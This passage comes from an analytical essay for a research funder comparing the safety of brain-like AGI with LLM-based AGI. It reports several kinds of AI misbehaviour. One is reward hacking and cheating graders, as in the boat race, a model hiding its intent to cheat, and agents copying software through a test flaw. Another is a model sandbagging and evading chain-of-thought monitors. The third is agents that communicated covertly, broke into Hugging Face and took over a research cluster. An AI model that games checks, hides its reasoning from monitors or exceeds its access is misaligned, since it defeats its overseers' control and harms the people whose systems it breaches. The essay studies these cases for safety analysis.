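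The logarithmic measure suits his purpose if, as he believes, later training only chooses among habits learned in pretraining. He warns that this may stop being true as developers train LLMs more heavily with rewards, and that developers should then worry more about deception. His contrast is therefore with LLMs that get most of their abilities from imitation.

Byrnes uses a hypothetical example to explain why the difference between LLMs and brain-like AGI matters for kindness. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of an LLM's behaviour is nice and stays nice, 3% is nice only until there is a chance to gain by betrayal, and the rest is confused or grumpy. Training on human ratings removes the confused and grumpy behaviour, but raters can't tell the two nice kinds apart. The result is about 95% reliable niceness and 5% treachery, still roughly twenty to one. The ratio is this favourable because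 LLMs learn from human writing, where most kindness is sincere. Rewarding the model for succeeding at difficult tasks by any means then tends to worsen it. A brain-like AGI would not start with this favourable ratio, because it would not have copied human behaviour.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes part of this contrast in a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*. He agrees that LLMs and MuZero-like systems can differ greatly in how hard they are to align, but expects many safety techniques to work on both. He also thinks developers who built a MuZero-like AGI would probably use an LLM as one of its parts, and that weaker versions would come first. If he is right, the finished AGI would still partly imitate humans, and researchers would have weaker versions to test. Byrnes's harshest conclusions apply to a design that contains no imitation, so a funder should find out whether a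 proposed system contains any.

### Two candidate solutions

Later chapters of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describe two broad ways of giving a brain-like AGI acceptable motives. In the first, which Byrnes calls controlled AGI, the programmers choose a motive, such as wanting to do what the supervisor wants, and try to install it fairly directly. He has sketched one method in which the AGI first learns about the world. The programmers then find the pattern in its world-model that stands for an idea such as "human flourishing" and set the critic to favour thoughts in which that pattern is active.

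Nobody has shown that this would work. The programmers would have to find the right pattern among all those unlabelled entries. The idea might also fit ordinary situations well but fit badly in the very strange ones a powerful AGI could bring about. Someone whose idea of flourishing comes from films of family picnics may have no clear view on whether to replace people's bodies with machines. Even a good starting motive could change as the AGI learned new ideas and had to decide how that motive applied to them.

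To build social-instinct AGI, researchers would work out which inborn circuits make most people care about one another, and write something similar into the reward function. Byrnes thinks the human genome does this with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Researchers would also have to decide what to do about jealousy and spite, which are social instincts too, and show that the code still worked in a machine with no human body or childhood.

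In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes outlined how such circuits might work. The brainstem can't directly tell what a person is thinking, but crude detectors, such as one that responds to the sound of a human voice, can help it pick out the moments when the person is thinking about somebody else. If that thought also calls up a faint version of the other person's feelings, the circuits can turn it into a pleasant or unpleasant signal. This kind of reward function depends partly on what the agent is thinking, not only on what it does or what happens around it. Byrnes calls such functions "non-behaviorist" and hopes they can avoid teaching the agent that misconduct is fine if nobody notices.

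In two essays of late 2025 he separated the signals into sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and painful to think the friend is suffering. This encourages people to help, but also to look away or decide that the sufferer doesn't count. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that others think well of you. It can make people proud of keeping a promise nobody would have checked, since they can imagine being admired for it, but it can also lead them to seek status and habitually dodge blame.

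These essays make the problem more specific but do not solve it. The circuits are still a hypothesis, and each reward has bad effects in people as well as good ones. An AGI that could manipulate its admirers might also find flattery easier to get than respect. Still, the essays describe mechanisms that neuroscientists can look for and programmers can try out in simple agents, so others can check whether the ideas are wrong.

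### LeCun's architecture as a second case

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a plan for a brain-inspired machine. The plan closely resembles Byrnes's model, but LeCun thinks such a machine would be safe.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an AI system with six parts. One perceives the surroundings, and a world-model predicts what would follow from a proposed action. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a cost module scores them, a short-term memory stores information, and a configurator prepares the other parts for the task. Within the cost module, a hard-wired intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. The intrinsic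 cost is therefore a reward function with the sign reversed.

In slides by LeCun (2022), the machine plans by choosing actions a₀, a₁ and so on to minimize the total cost C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), starting from the present state s₀. The world-model predicts each state from the previous state and action: s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t). The machine then performs the first action and plans again.

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts them with LLMs, whose makers rely on fine-tuning. His reasons are that the machine's objective is explicit, that programmers can put behavioural limits into the hard-wired cost, where later training can't change them, and that the machine predicts what an action would lead to before taking it. In a 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting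 without this ability to predict might be dangerous.

These features could make a household robot much safer. Its makers can measure its grip force and its distance from the nearest person, and heavily penalize moving too fast. But sensors can't measure deception or respect for human wishes so easily. Hard-wiring also protects a bad formula from change just as well as a good one, and a machine that predicts a harmful result will avoid it only if the formula penalizes that result.

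Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to kind, controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what to put into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, among others. An AI that minds running out of battery power has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious one has a reason to seek new experiences without permission. Removing these drives would not be enough, because an AI that wants to design a better solar cell has similar reasons.

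The paper also suggests that the machine should enjoy human company and praise, and find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to turn this into a program. People would watch video from a robot's cameras and answer questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or somebody is praising the robot. A neural network would learn to predict the combined score, and programmers would then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

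He imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, and they thank it deliriously. The scene would score high on company, joy and praise, and low on pain. He adds that a high score would not automatically make the AI want this, just as people who have never taken heroin don't usually crave it. But the AI would search a huge range of possible plans, and the frozen network and the critic would have to score situations unlike any they had learned from, so the search would tend to find their mistakes. For example, an AI might find that films with a certain odd texture score better than any real happiness.

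Byrnes concedes that he had to guess what LeCun meant about social drives, because the paper gives them only a few phrases. He also considers the reply that every part of an early plan is sketchy, and answers with an analogy. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and planned to work out later whether it would care about humans, people would want the other work to stop until that question had an answer. The analogy is persuasive for a machine as capable as a person, but weaker for the factory and household systems that would probably come first.

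*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might deal with his objections. It also recommends studying the design's safety even if nobody intends to build it, as practice in finding flaws in safety proposals that AI systems write.

LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed poor oversight and leaky test environments for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying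 to understand how the test's scorer worked. Better containment would have stopped them, as LeCun says, but agents that go to such lengths over a score are also what Byrnes warns about. The agents were not built to LeCun's design, so the incident is weak evidence about whether his own machine would behave better.

Whether Yann LeCun's architecture is safe matters in practice because investors are already funding work on it. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that use world-models to choose their actions, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He does not expect human-level results next year. Still, the investors are paying for faster progress on a design whose hard-wired objectives, at least in the published version, are mostly a list of suggestions.

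### Reasons to expect better

Humans are the best evidence that Byrnes's problem has a solution. Most people do not betray their friends whenever they could get away with it. If Byrnes's theory is right, the brain already runs this kind of learning algorithm, so some combination of reward function and upbringing must produce reasonably decent agents. Byrnes agrees, and his social-instinct approach depends on it.

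How reassuring the human example is depends on what the programmers copy. Psychopaths have human learning algorithms too, so the algorithms alone don't guarantee decency. Even kind people sometimes put themselves first, and they live among others of roughly equal strength. Their behavior is little evidence of how a person would act if they could think a thousand times faster than everyone else and make copies of themselves.

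Byrnes gives two further reasons for being less pessimistic than some of his colleagues. Evolution could shape human wants only indirectly, by designing drives that then shaped each person's wants over a lifetime. Programmers can write the AGI's drives directly, which removes one place where things can go wrong. He also thinks an AGI could be highly capable and still care about how it behaves as well as about results, as people do when they sincerely want to be a good friend.

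A commenter under his post objects that such wants may not last. Someone disgusted by insects may happily build a robot to pick them up, and an AGI that objected only to personally killing people might likewise build a successor without that objection. Byrnes replies that a person who builds a robot to murder you is still being a bad friend, so some wants of this kind may extend to what one's creations do. He is unsure whether that would hold for a much more intelligent agent, and nobody has tested it.

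Jeff Hawkins, a brain theorist who co-founded the research company Numenta, denies that the danger exists in this form. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, to a map: it learns how the world is arranged but has no goals. He argues that hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain, so a machine with only the cortex-like part would not want to survive or dominate unless somebody deliberately added such drives.

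Hawkins and Byrnes both separate the part that learns from the part that supplies drives, and on that basis Hawkins has a good case that a machine that only answers questions would be safe. But people will also want machines that run laboratories and companies, and those machines need some way to determine which outcomes to pursue. Hawkins accepts that designers would have to supply goals and expects them to be able to choose safe ones, but Byrnes thinks this problem is unsolved. A reward for inventing better solar cells would be enough to create the danger he describes, even if no one deliberately made the machine ambitious.

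*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Patrick Mineault and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways that studying the brain could help with AI safety in general. They include building simulated animals, copying how the senses represent the world so that AI systems are harder to fool, training AI on brain recordings, and working out what the brain's learning algorithms optimize. The last comes closest to what Byrnes needs because it covers the signals that steer learning.

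Later results address different parts of the problem. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The model then predicted how the cells would respond to kinds of images that were not in its training. This is progress towards the simulated animals, but it concerns vision rather than motivation. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that are active while a mouse is alone and others that respond when it rejoins company. A social-instinct AGI would need this sort of circuit, although a need for company is very different from concern for a companion's welfare.

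### What reward-trained agents have done

Nobody can run an experiment on a brain-like AGI, but simpler agents have already shown several of the failures that Byrnes predicts. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and didn't finish the race. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

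In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco et al. (2022) tested what an agent learns when its reward is correct. They trained it to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This supports the hope that varied training will produce the intended motives, at least where programmers know what to vary.

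In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a system optimises a learned reward. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then trained language models to score well with the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while those from the original judge rose at first and then fell. This result supports Byrnes's doubts about using a frozen network as a reward function. But the overtrained systems became worse rather than cleverly dangerous, and a critic of Byrnes could expect the same of brain-like AGI. Byrnes replies that human ratings only adjust an LLM that already has its abilities, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its abilities by pursuing rewards.

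*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), is the closest test of the "don't get caught" problem. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and used a second model to read its written reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The model was an LLM, so the result can't settle how often a brain-like AGI would do the same, but it does show that real training can teach the lesson Byrnes worries about.

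### What would change the verdict

On this evidence, brain-like AGI does not pass. Its motives would depend on a reward function that nobody knows how to write, and the proposed fixes are still being researched. This conclusion depends heavily on Byrnes's account of the brain, which he presents as a hypothesis that other scientists dispute.

One of his central claims is that the cortex learns from scratch, so any inborn motives must come from elsewhere. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he lists Hawkins, Dileep George and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably accept most of it. Steven Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists would probably reject it because they believe the cortex contains inborn, specialised abilities. Researchers who think evolution gives the cortex something like a pretrained network would probably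 reject it too.

If they are right, a programmer who copied only the cortex's learning algorithm would leave out some of human nature, and perhaps some intelligence too. A programmer who also copied the inborn content might get some human motives with it. Those could make the machine kinder, but could equally make it aggressive or status-seeking. An error in Byrnes's neuroscience would therefore reopen the question of whether brain-like AGI is safe, but would not show that it is.

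| Finding | How it would change the verdict | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward function comes with a convincing explanation of why an AGI would care about people | Much more favourable | Invite critics to find loopholes, then test small agents in situations that their training did not cover |
| Agents without social rewards become reliably considerate by living among others | More favourable, and strong evidence against Byrnes | Give simulated agents chances to gain by cheating where nobody could catch them |
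| The cortex has inborn social motives of its own | Uncertain, since it depends on which motives and whether programmers copy them | Compare young animals before and after social experience |
| Caring behaviour survives without the hypothalamic circuits that seem to drive it | Weakens the case for copying those circuits | Switch cells off in animals and measure parenting and helping, as well as general activity |
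| The planned AGI would get much of its behaviour from an LLM | More favourable if the imitation survives later training | Compare behaviour before and after heavy training on rewards |
| Agents learn to hide misconduct even when the reward depends on their thoughts | Less favourable, especially for social-instinct AGI | Repeat the OpenAI experiment with Byrnes's kind of reward |

Some of these tests need only small simulated agents and could begin now. The animal experiments would take longer, and even a clear result in mice would leave doubt about whether it holds in people. With small agents, a failed test would be more informative than a passed one, because an agent too simple to deceive anyone can pass a test of honesty without being honest.

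## Comparing brain-like AGI with the AI that would be built instead

On present evidence brain-like AGI fails the safety test, but a foundation can't decide whether to fund research on it from that alone. Even if the foundation refuses a grant, other people will keep trying to build AGI from LLMs, and if they get there first, everyone will face the dangers of their system. The foundation therefore needs to know whether brain-like AGI would be safer than whatever would be built otherwise.

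### Counting the danger of the alternative

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that brain-like AGI would have a 60% chance of causing catastrophe if it came first, and LLM-based AGI a 20% chance. If grants raise the chance that brain-like AGI comes first from 20% to 25%, the overall risk rises from 28% to 30%. But if LLM-based AGI had a 70% chance of causing catastrophe, the same grants would lower the overall risk from 68% to 67.5%, even though brain-like AGI would be as dangerous as before. The change in overall risk is the change in the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of catastrophe.

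If we keep the 20% figure but LLMs are almost certain to reach AGI first, the same grants might raise brain-like AGI's chance of coming first only from 2% to 2.5%. The risk would then rise by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, so holding back the research would avoid a tenth as much risk.

The risk estimate for each route has to include the risk from whatever AI it leads to. Byrnes thinks a clumsy LLM-based AGI might invent a brain-like one within a year or two. If that possibility raised the risk of the LLM route from 20% to 50%, the original grants would add only half a percentage point of risk. This calculation does not include any help that published brain research might give the LLM-based AGI in building a brain-like successor sooner.

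Asking what would happen anyway can also mislead. In a comment on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one reader called this the main question to settle. Testing something similar to a risky agent under controlled conditions is plainly good if people are about to release that agent, but may do harm if nobody would have built it. The reader warned that this reasoning gets harder when several developers apply it to one another, since each could expect the others to build a dangerous system and so build one itself.

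### How close LLMs are to AGI

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it already had an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would not have to be an AGI, which must get things done across many domains, but it could help invent one, possibly a brain-like one.

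Byrnes does not expect LLMs to scale up to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he named this as his main disagreement with most people who work on AI safety. LeCun has spent decades arguing for other designs, which could in theory learn more effectively than even the largest LLM, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

Humans started in prehistoric Africa with much the same brains they have now, and they invented language, science and industry with nobody to teach them. Byrnes thinks LLMs as we know them could not make that kind of progress, even if millions of them were sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years.

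One reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post by Byrnes on the same theme, replied that LLMs were getting better at continual learning, citing Sakana AI's work on quickly updating a model from a document. But updating a model from an existing document is much easier than working out what to write in it.

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the success of LLMs is the main reason anybody expects AGI soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. If LLMs fizzle out, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years.

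A funder can't easily tell from next year's systems whether Byrnes is right that humans can figure things out in a way that LLMs never will. In the comments on his July 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he repeated this claim but admitted that he finds it tricky to turn it into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will do.

The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to species on an evolutionary tree, where what matters is how recently two of them shared an ancestor. Even an AGI that needed a new approach would very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it could inherit a lot from today's systems. Byrnes accepts that superintelligence might come out of LLM research, but thinks it would work very differently from today's LLMs.

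What a funder believes about LLMs changes what holding back would achieve.

| What happens with LLMs | Effect of holding back brain research | What the funder most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| They reach AGI within a few years | Hardly changes which AGI comes first, but might delay a brain-like successor | How safe LLM-based AGI is, and what it would go on to build |
| They stop short, and brain-like AGI comes next | Delays the first AGI and leaves more time for safety work | How soon other people would do the same research |
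| They and brain-like AGI are about equally close | Might decide which comes first | Which of the two is more dangerous |

Byrnes's expectations put him in the middle row. He thinks the alternative to brain-like AGI soon is mainly brain-like AGI later, so whether LLMs are nicer has little effect on his choice, though it would matter a great deal to someone who thinks LLMs and brain-like AGI are in a close race.

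### Reading an LLM's reasoning

LLMs have a safety advantage that brain-like AGI would probably lack. Before answering a hard question, a modern reasoning model writes out its steps, mostly in ordinary words that people or other programs can read. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes monitoring it as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper had about forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

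They think the text is informative partly because the models need it. Nearly all leading systems use a type of network called a transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce the next piece of text. Longer reasoning has to pass through the written words, which serve as working memory. The models learned to write from people, so they tend to use those words in their usual sense. On easier tasks they often write out their reasoning without needing to, but this habit is less dependable than need.

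A brain-like AGI would think in its world-model, which would contain millions of unlabelled entries. It might talk to itself as people do, but its design would not require it to put long chains of reasoning into words.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model can leave an incriminating step out of its written reasoning, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. They also listed developments that could make the written reasoning less useful. More training on results rewards whatever leads to the right answer, whether or not a person could follow it. Training the reasoning to look acceptable could teach the model to hide things, as in the OpenAI experiment where a penalised model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. New designs might let a model reason at length without writing it down.

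Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and inferred from this that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

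OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Astra could be both better behaved and harder to check. But if some of the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, part of the improvement could be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning. In the tests where Astra evaded monitors, people had asked it to, so the results show that it can evade them but not that it is inclined to.

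The new design that Korbak and colleagues worried about may already have arrived. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the method and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily blame the loops for Astra's own opacity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki by asking the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 warning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out.

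### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The LLM agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been heavily trained with rewards, and the trouble started during that training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a missing file. In many of these training runs, OpenAI had not given the agents any way to communicate. Two weeks later an agent found a way onto the internet, and agents shared the method through the server.

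Heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. The agents' message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the server, but they had made another by 8 July. On 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, and others used what it had found to get into Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents coordinated the hack through the board over several days. By 19 July agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

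The agents had been working on a test of hacking skills, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the right answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

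OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and weak points in the test setup during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to copy the original program, and received a high reward. Byrnes expects a capable planner to find unforeseen loopholes like this one.

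Some experts think the word "rogue" is misleading. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the system had done what it was asked by cheating, much as LeCun argued. That may well be right about motive, but it is not very reassuring, because Byrnes's outer misalignment doesn't require rebellion either.

Other details suggest that the agents were still some way from the ruthless planner that Byrnes describes. Some refused to take part, calling the attack unethical, and some destroyed material to keep private data from getting out. One hesitated because its action was "arguably unauthorized", while another dropped its objections when a different agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around its public products could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. The agents' reasoning was also readable. OpenAI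 says its current monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the limits on their work. The claim that training reinforced the cheating, which matters most for a comparison with brain-like AGI, therefore rests mainly on the company's own investigation, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

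### Whether reward training wears away the difference

LLMs seem safer than brain-like AGI largely because they learned from human writing, but developers now train them on much more than that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger training on text, between 2018 and 2023, to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that training on tasks whose answers a computer can check became the main new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

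Byrnes thinks there are only two practical ways for an AI to do something impressive. It can imitate people who know how, or it can search for actions that achieve a goal, which he calls consequentialism. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Either some other design will go further, or developers will change LLMs until they too depend on consequentialism. He expects a ruthless system in both cases unless someone finds a way to prevent it. If he is right, the safety advantage of LLMs lasts only until developers push them past human knowledge.

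In the sealed box, for example, the LLMs would continually come up with new ideas and need a way to decide which to keep. Byrnes thinks that only a test of what works would prevent errors from piling up. Over simulated centuries, what the models had learned from human writing would matter less and less. One reader objected that people in the same box would also keep what works, without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. An LLM that had picked up something like those instincts from human writing might keep using them to judge new ideas.

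Byrnes argued that reward training had not gone far in transforming LLMs by July 2026, because their chains of thought would otherwise be much harder to read. He contrasted LLMs with a teenager who takes up number theory and becomes an expert many years later. Her expert notes would baffle her younger self, whereas people can still mostly follow what LLMs write. A reader replied that a model could reason in new ways internally while its notes stayed legible, as a chess player can record a new insight in the usual notation. Byrnes agreed that some of this could be happening, but he did not think it amounted to a complete transformation.

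Another reader thought Byrnes was measuring the wrong thing. The reader argued that nearly all the information in an LLM comes from human text, but much of it is facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while goals and ways of reasoning make up far less of it and matter far more. The reader added that nobody can say how quickly reward training dilutes the niceness that came before it. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view overall. He said he could not work out a limit from first principles, but that people now had some evidence from actual models.

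In one of Byrnes's own examples, a problem takes 20 steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, so it will practically never solve the problem. If reward training raises the chance to 95% per step, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. Byrnes's point was that the model has learned no new kind of step and has only become better at choosing among those it already knew. This is less reassuring for safety, since the same arithmetic applies to a break-in that takes 20 steps.

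Reward training seems to move LLMs towards the failures that Byrnes predicts for brain-like AGI, but nobody yet knows how far. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer remarked that Anthropic's programming agent had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly. OpenAI's newest model broke fewer rules in tests than the one before. A funder should compare brain-like AGI with LLMs as they will be near AGI. The more of those LLMs' training consists of rewards, the less we can infer about them from today's friendly chatbots.

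### Bostrom's ranking in 2014

Some earlier comparisons of AGI designs are old enough to check. Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of three routes, behind whole brain emulation and AI built from the ground up. He argued in The Conversation that programmers who work from mathematical first principles have to understand what they are doing, whereas those who borrow from biology can succeed without understanding much, like a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. He wanted the builders of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more intelligent.

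He had the same objection to what he called brute force. His example was the large-scale use of genetic algorithms, programs that improve by variation and selection. Enough computing power can partly make up for a lack of insight.

Nobody has built neuromorphic AGI, so Bostrom's ranking remains untested. The route that has since come closest to AGI was not one of the three and most resembles brute force. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by doing more or less the same thing with a million times as much training. Bostrom was right that people could make a lot of progress without much understanding. In 2026 OpenAI had to search through its agents' written reasoning to work out why they had attacked another company.

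But his reason counts against LLMs as well as brain-like AGI, so it does not help a funder choose between them. He also did not foresee that a system could do much of its thinking in readable English even though its makers understood it poorly. LLMs do this because developers happened to train them on human text, and it has given developers a way to catch misbehaviour that theorems have not.

### Christiano's case for language-model agents

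Christiano argued more narrowly in July 2023 that speeding up agents built from language models was neutral for safety or perhaps good. He had in mind programs such as AutoGPT, which asks a language model for one step at a time. Such an agent takes steps that a person would approve of, and people can read the messages between its parts. He thought these agents would also need smaller models than other methods to reach any given level of ability, which would leave less room for hidden deception. It seemed to him that they could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by cheating.

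His other argument was about timing. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, later progress would take half a day longer, because developers would already have used up the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much when AI is very powerful as it was in 2023, since researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. The half day gained later would therefore make up for the day lost at the start. He accepted that the later gain could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 of a day, so the net result could range from losing one day of 2023 safety research to gaining 0.8 of a day. Because the answer was so uncertain, he did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose. He used the estimate to argue that publishing tests of what agents can do would cause little harm.

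A critic in the comments expected developers to train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, because that would be the fastest way to improve them. The critic thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop and predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful. Christiano answered that such training would make at most a marginal difference, and bet that the gap between what models could do with and without step-by-step reasoning would widen.

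Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter more and more, and the critic was right about the training, since reward training on whole tasks had become a major stage by 2025. Serious reward hacking also appeared. Whether it came before agents were as useful as people depends on the kind of work, because by then agents were already doing a large share of some companies' programming. The evidence on whether written reasoning is faithful is mixed. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but a few weeks earlier investigators could follow the Hugging Face attack largely by reading what the agents wrote. Nobody can check the timing argument, because we don't know how fast AI would have advanced if developers had ignored agents in 2023.

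Christiano told the critic that he meant only agents made from readable parts, and he revised the post to make that clearer. But developers changed how they made agents and kept the name. A funder who had read his post as a reason to support language-model agents in general would have been supporting something he never judged safe.

Korbak and colleagues did better, though they looked only a year or so ahead. They named particular changes in training and design that would make a model's reasoning harder to read, and reasoning has since become harder to read in at least one leading model. A foundation that judges brain-like AGI today could likewise write down which features its judgement depends on, such as the source of the reward or the use of readable text, and reconsider that judgement when developers change them.

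### Designs meant to be safe from the start

Some people would rather replace the AI that would otherwise be built than compare it with brain-like AGI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to account for its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty. In Byrnes's terms, the design has a world-model but no actor and no reward for changing the world.

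They give much stronger evidence that agents are dangerous than that the alternative is safe. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, but for the Scientist AI they offer a design and arguments for it, without a working system of comparable ability. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably bring about a result and then carrying out the answer. Companies that want machines to run their laboratories would have a strong reason to do this.

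Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guard that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if that risk is too high. This is a better prospect for a funder because a guard could be useful even if LLM-based or brain-like AGI came first. The guard would still need enough knowledge to evaluate the agent's plans, which is the difficulty Byrnes raises about weaker systems supervising stronger ones.

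Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would enforce a ban on everyone else, though anyone could still develop narrow AI. Without a race, the consortium could take as long as it needed to find a safe design, even one that was slower or more expensive to build.

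The proposal contains no evidence that any particular design is safe, so the consortium would still have to make the comparison that funders face now. It also deliberately leaves out whether countries would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it. Bostrom's doubts about bans apply fully here, though Nielsen would answer that an imperfect ban can still gain time. No such consortium exists in 2026. If a foundation thinks one is likely within ten years or so, it has more reason to hold back research that would hasten brain-like AGI, because the delay might last until there is a consortium to use it.

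## Working out what a line of brain research speeds up

A foundation that wants to hold back the research leading to brain-like AGI can't identify that research from the title of a grant proposal. A team that maps the wiring of a mouse's brain might help someone work out how the cortex learns, why mice care for their pups, or both, depending on which regions the team maps, what else it measures, and who uses the results.

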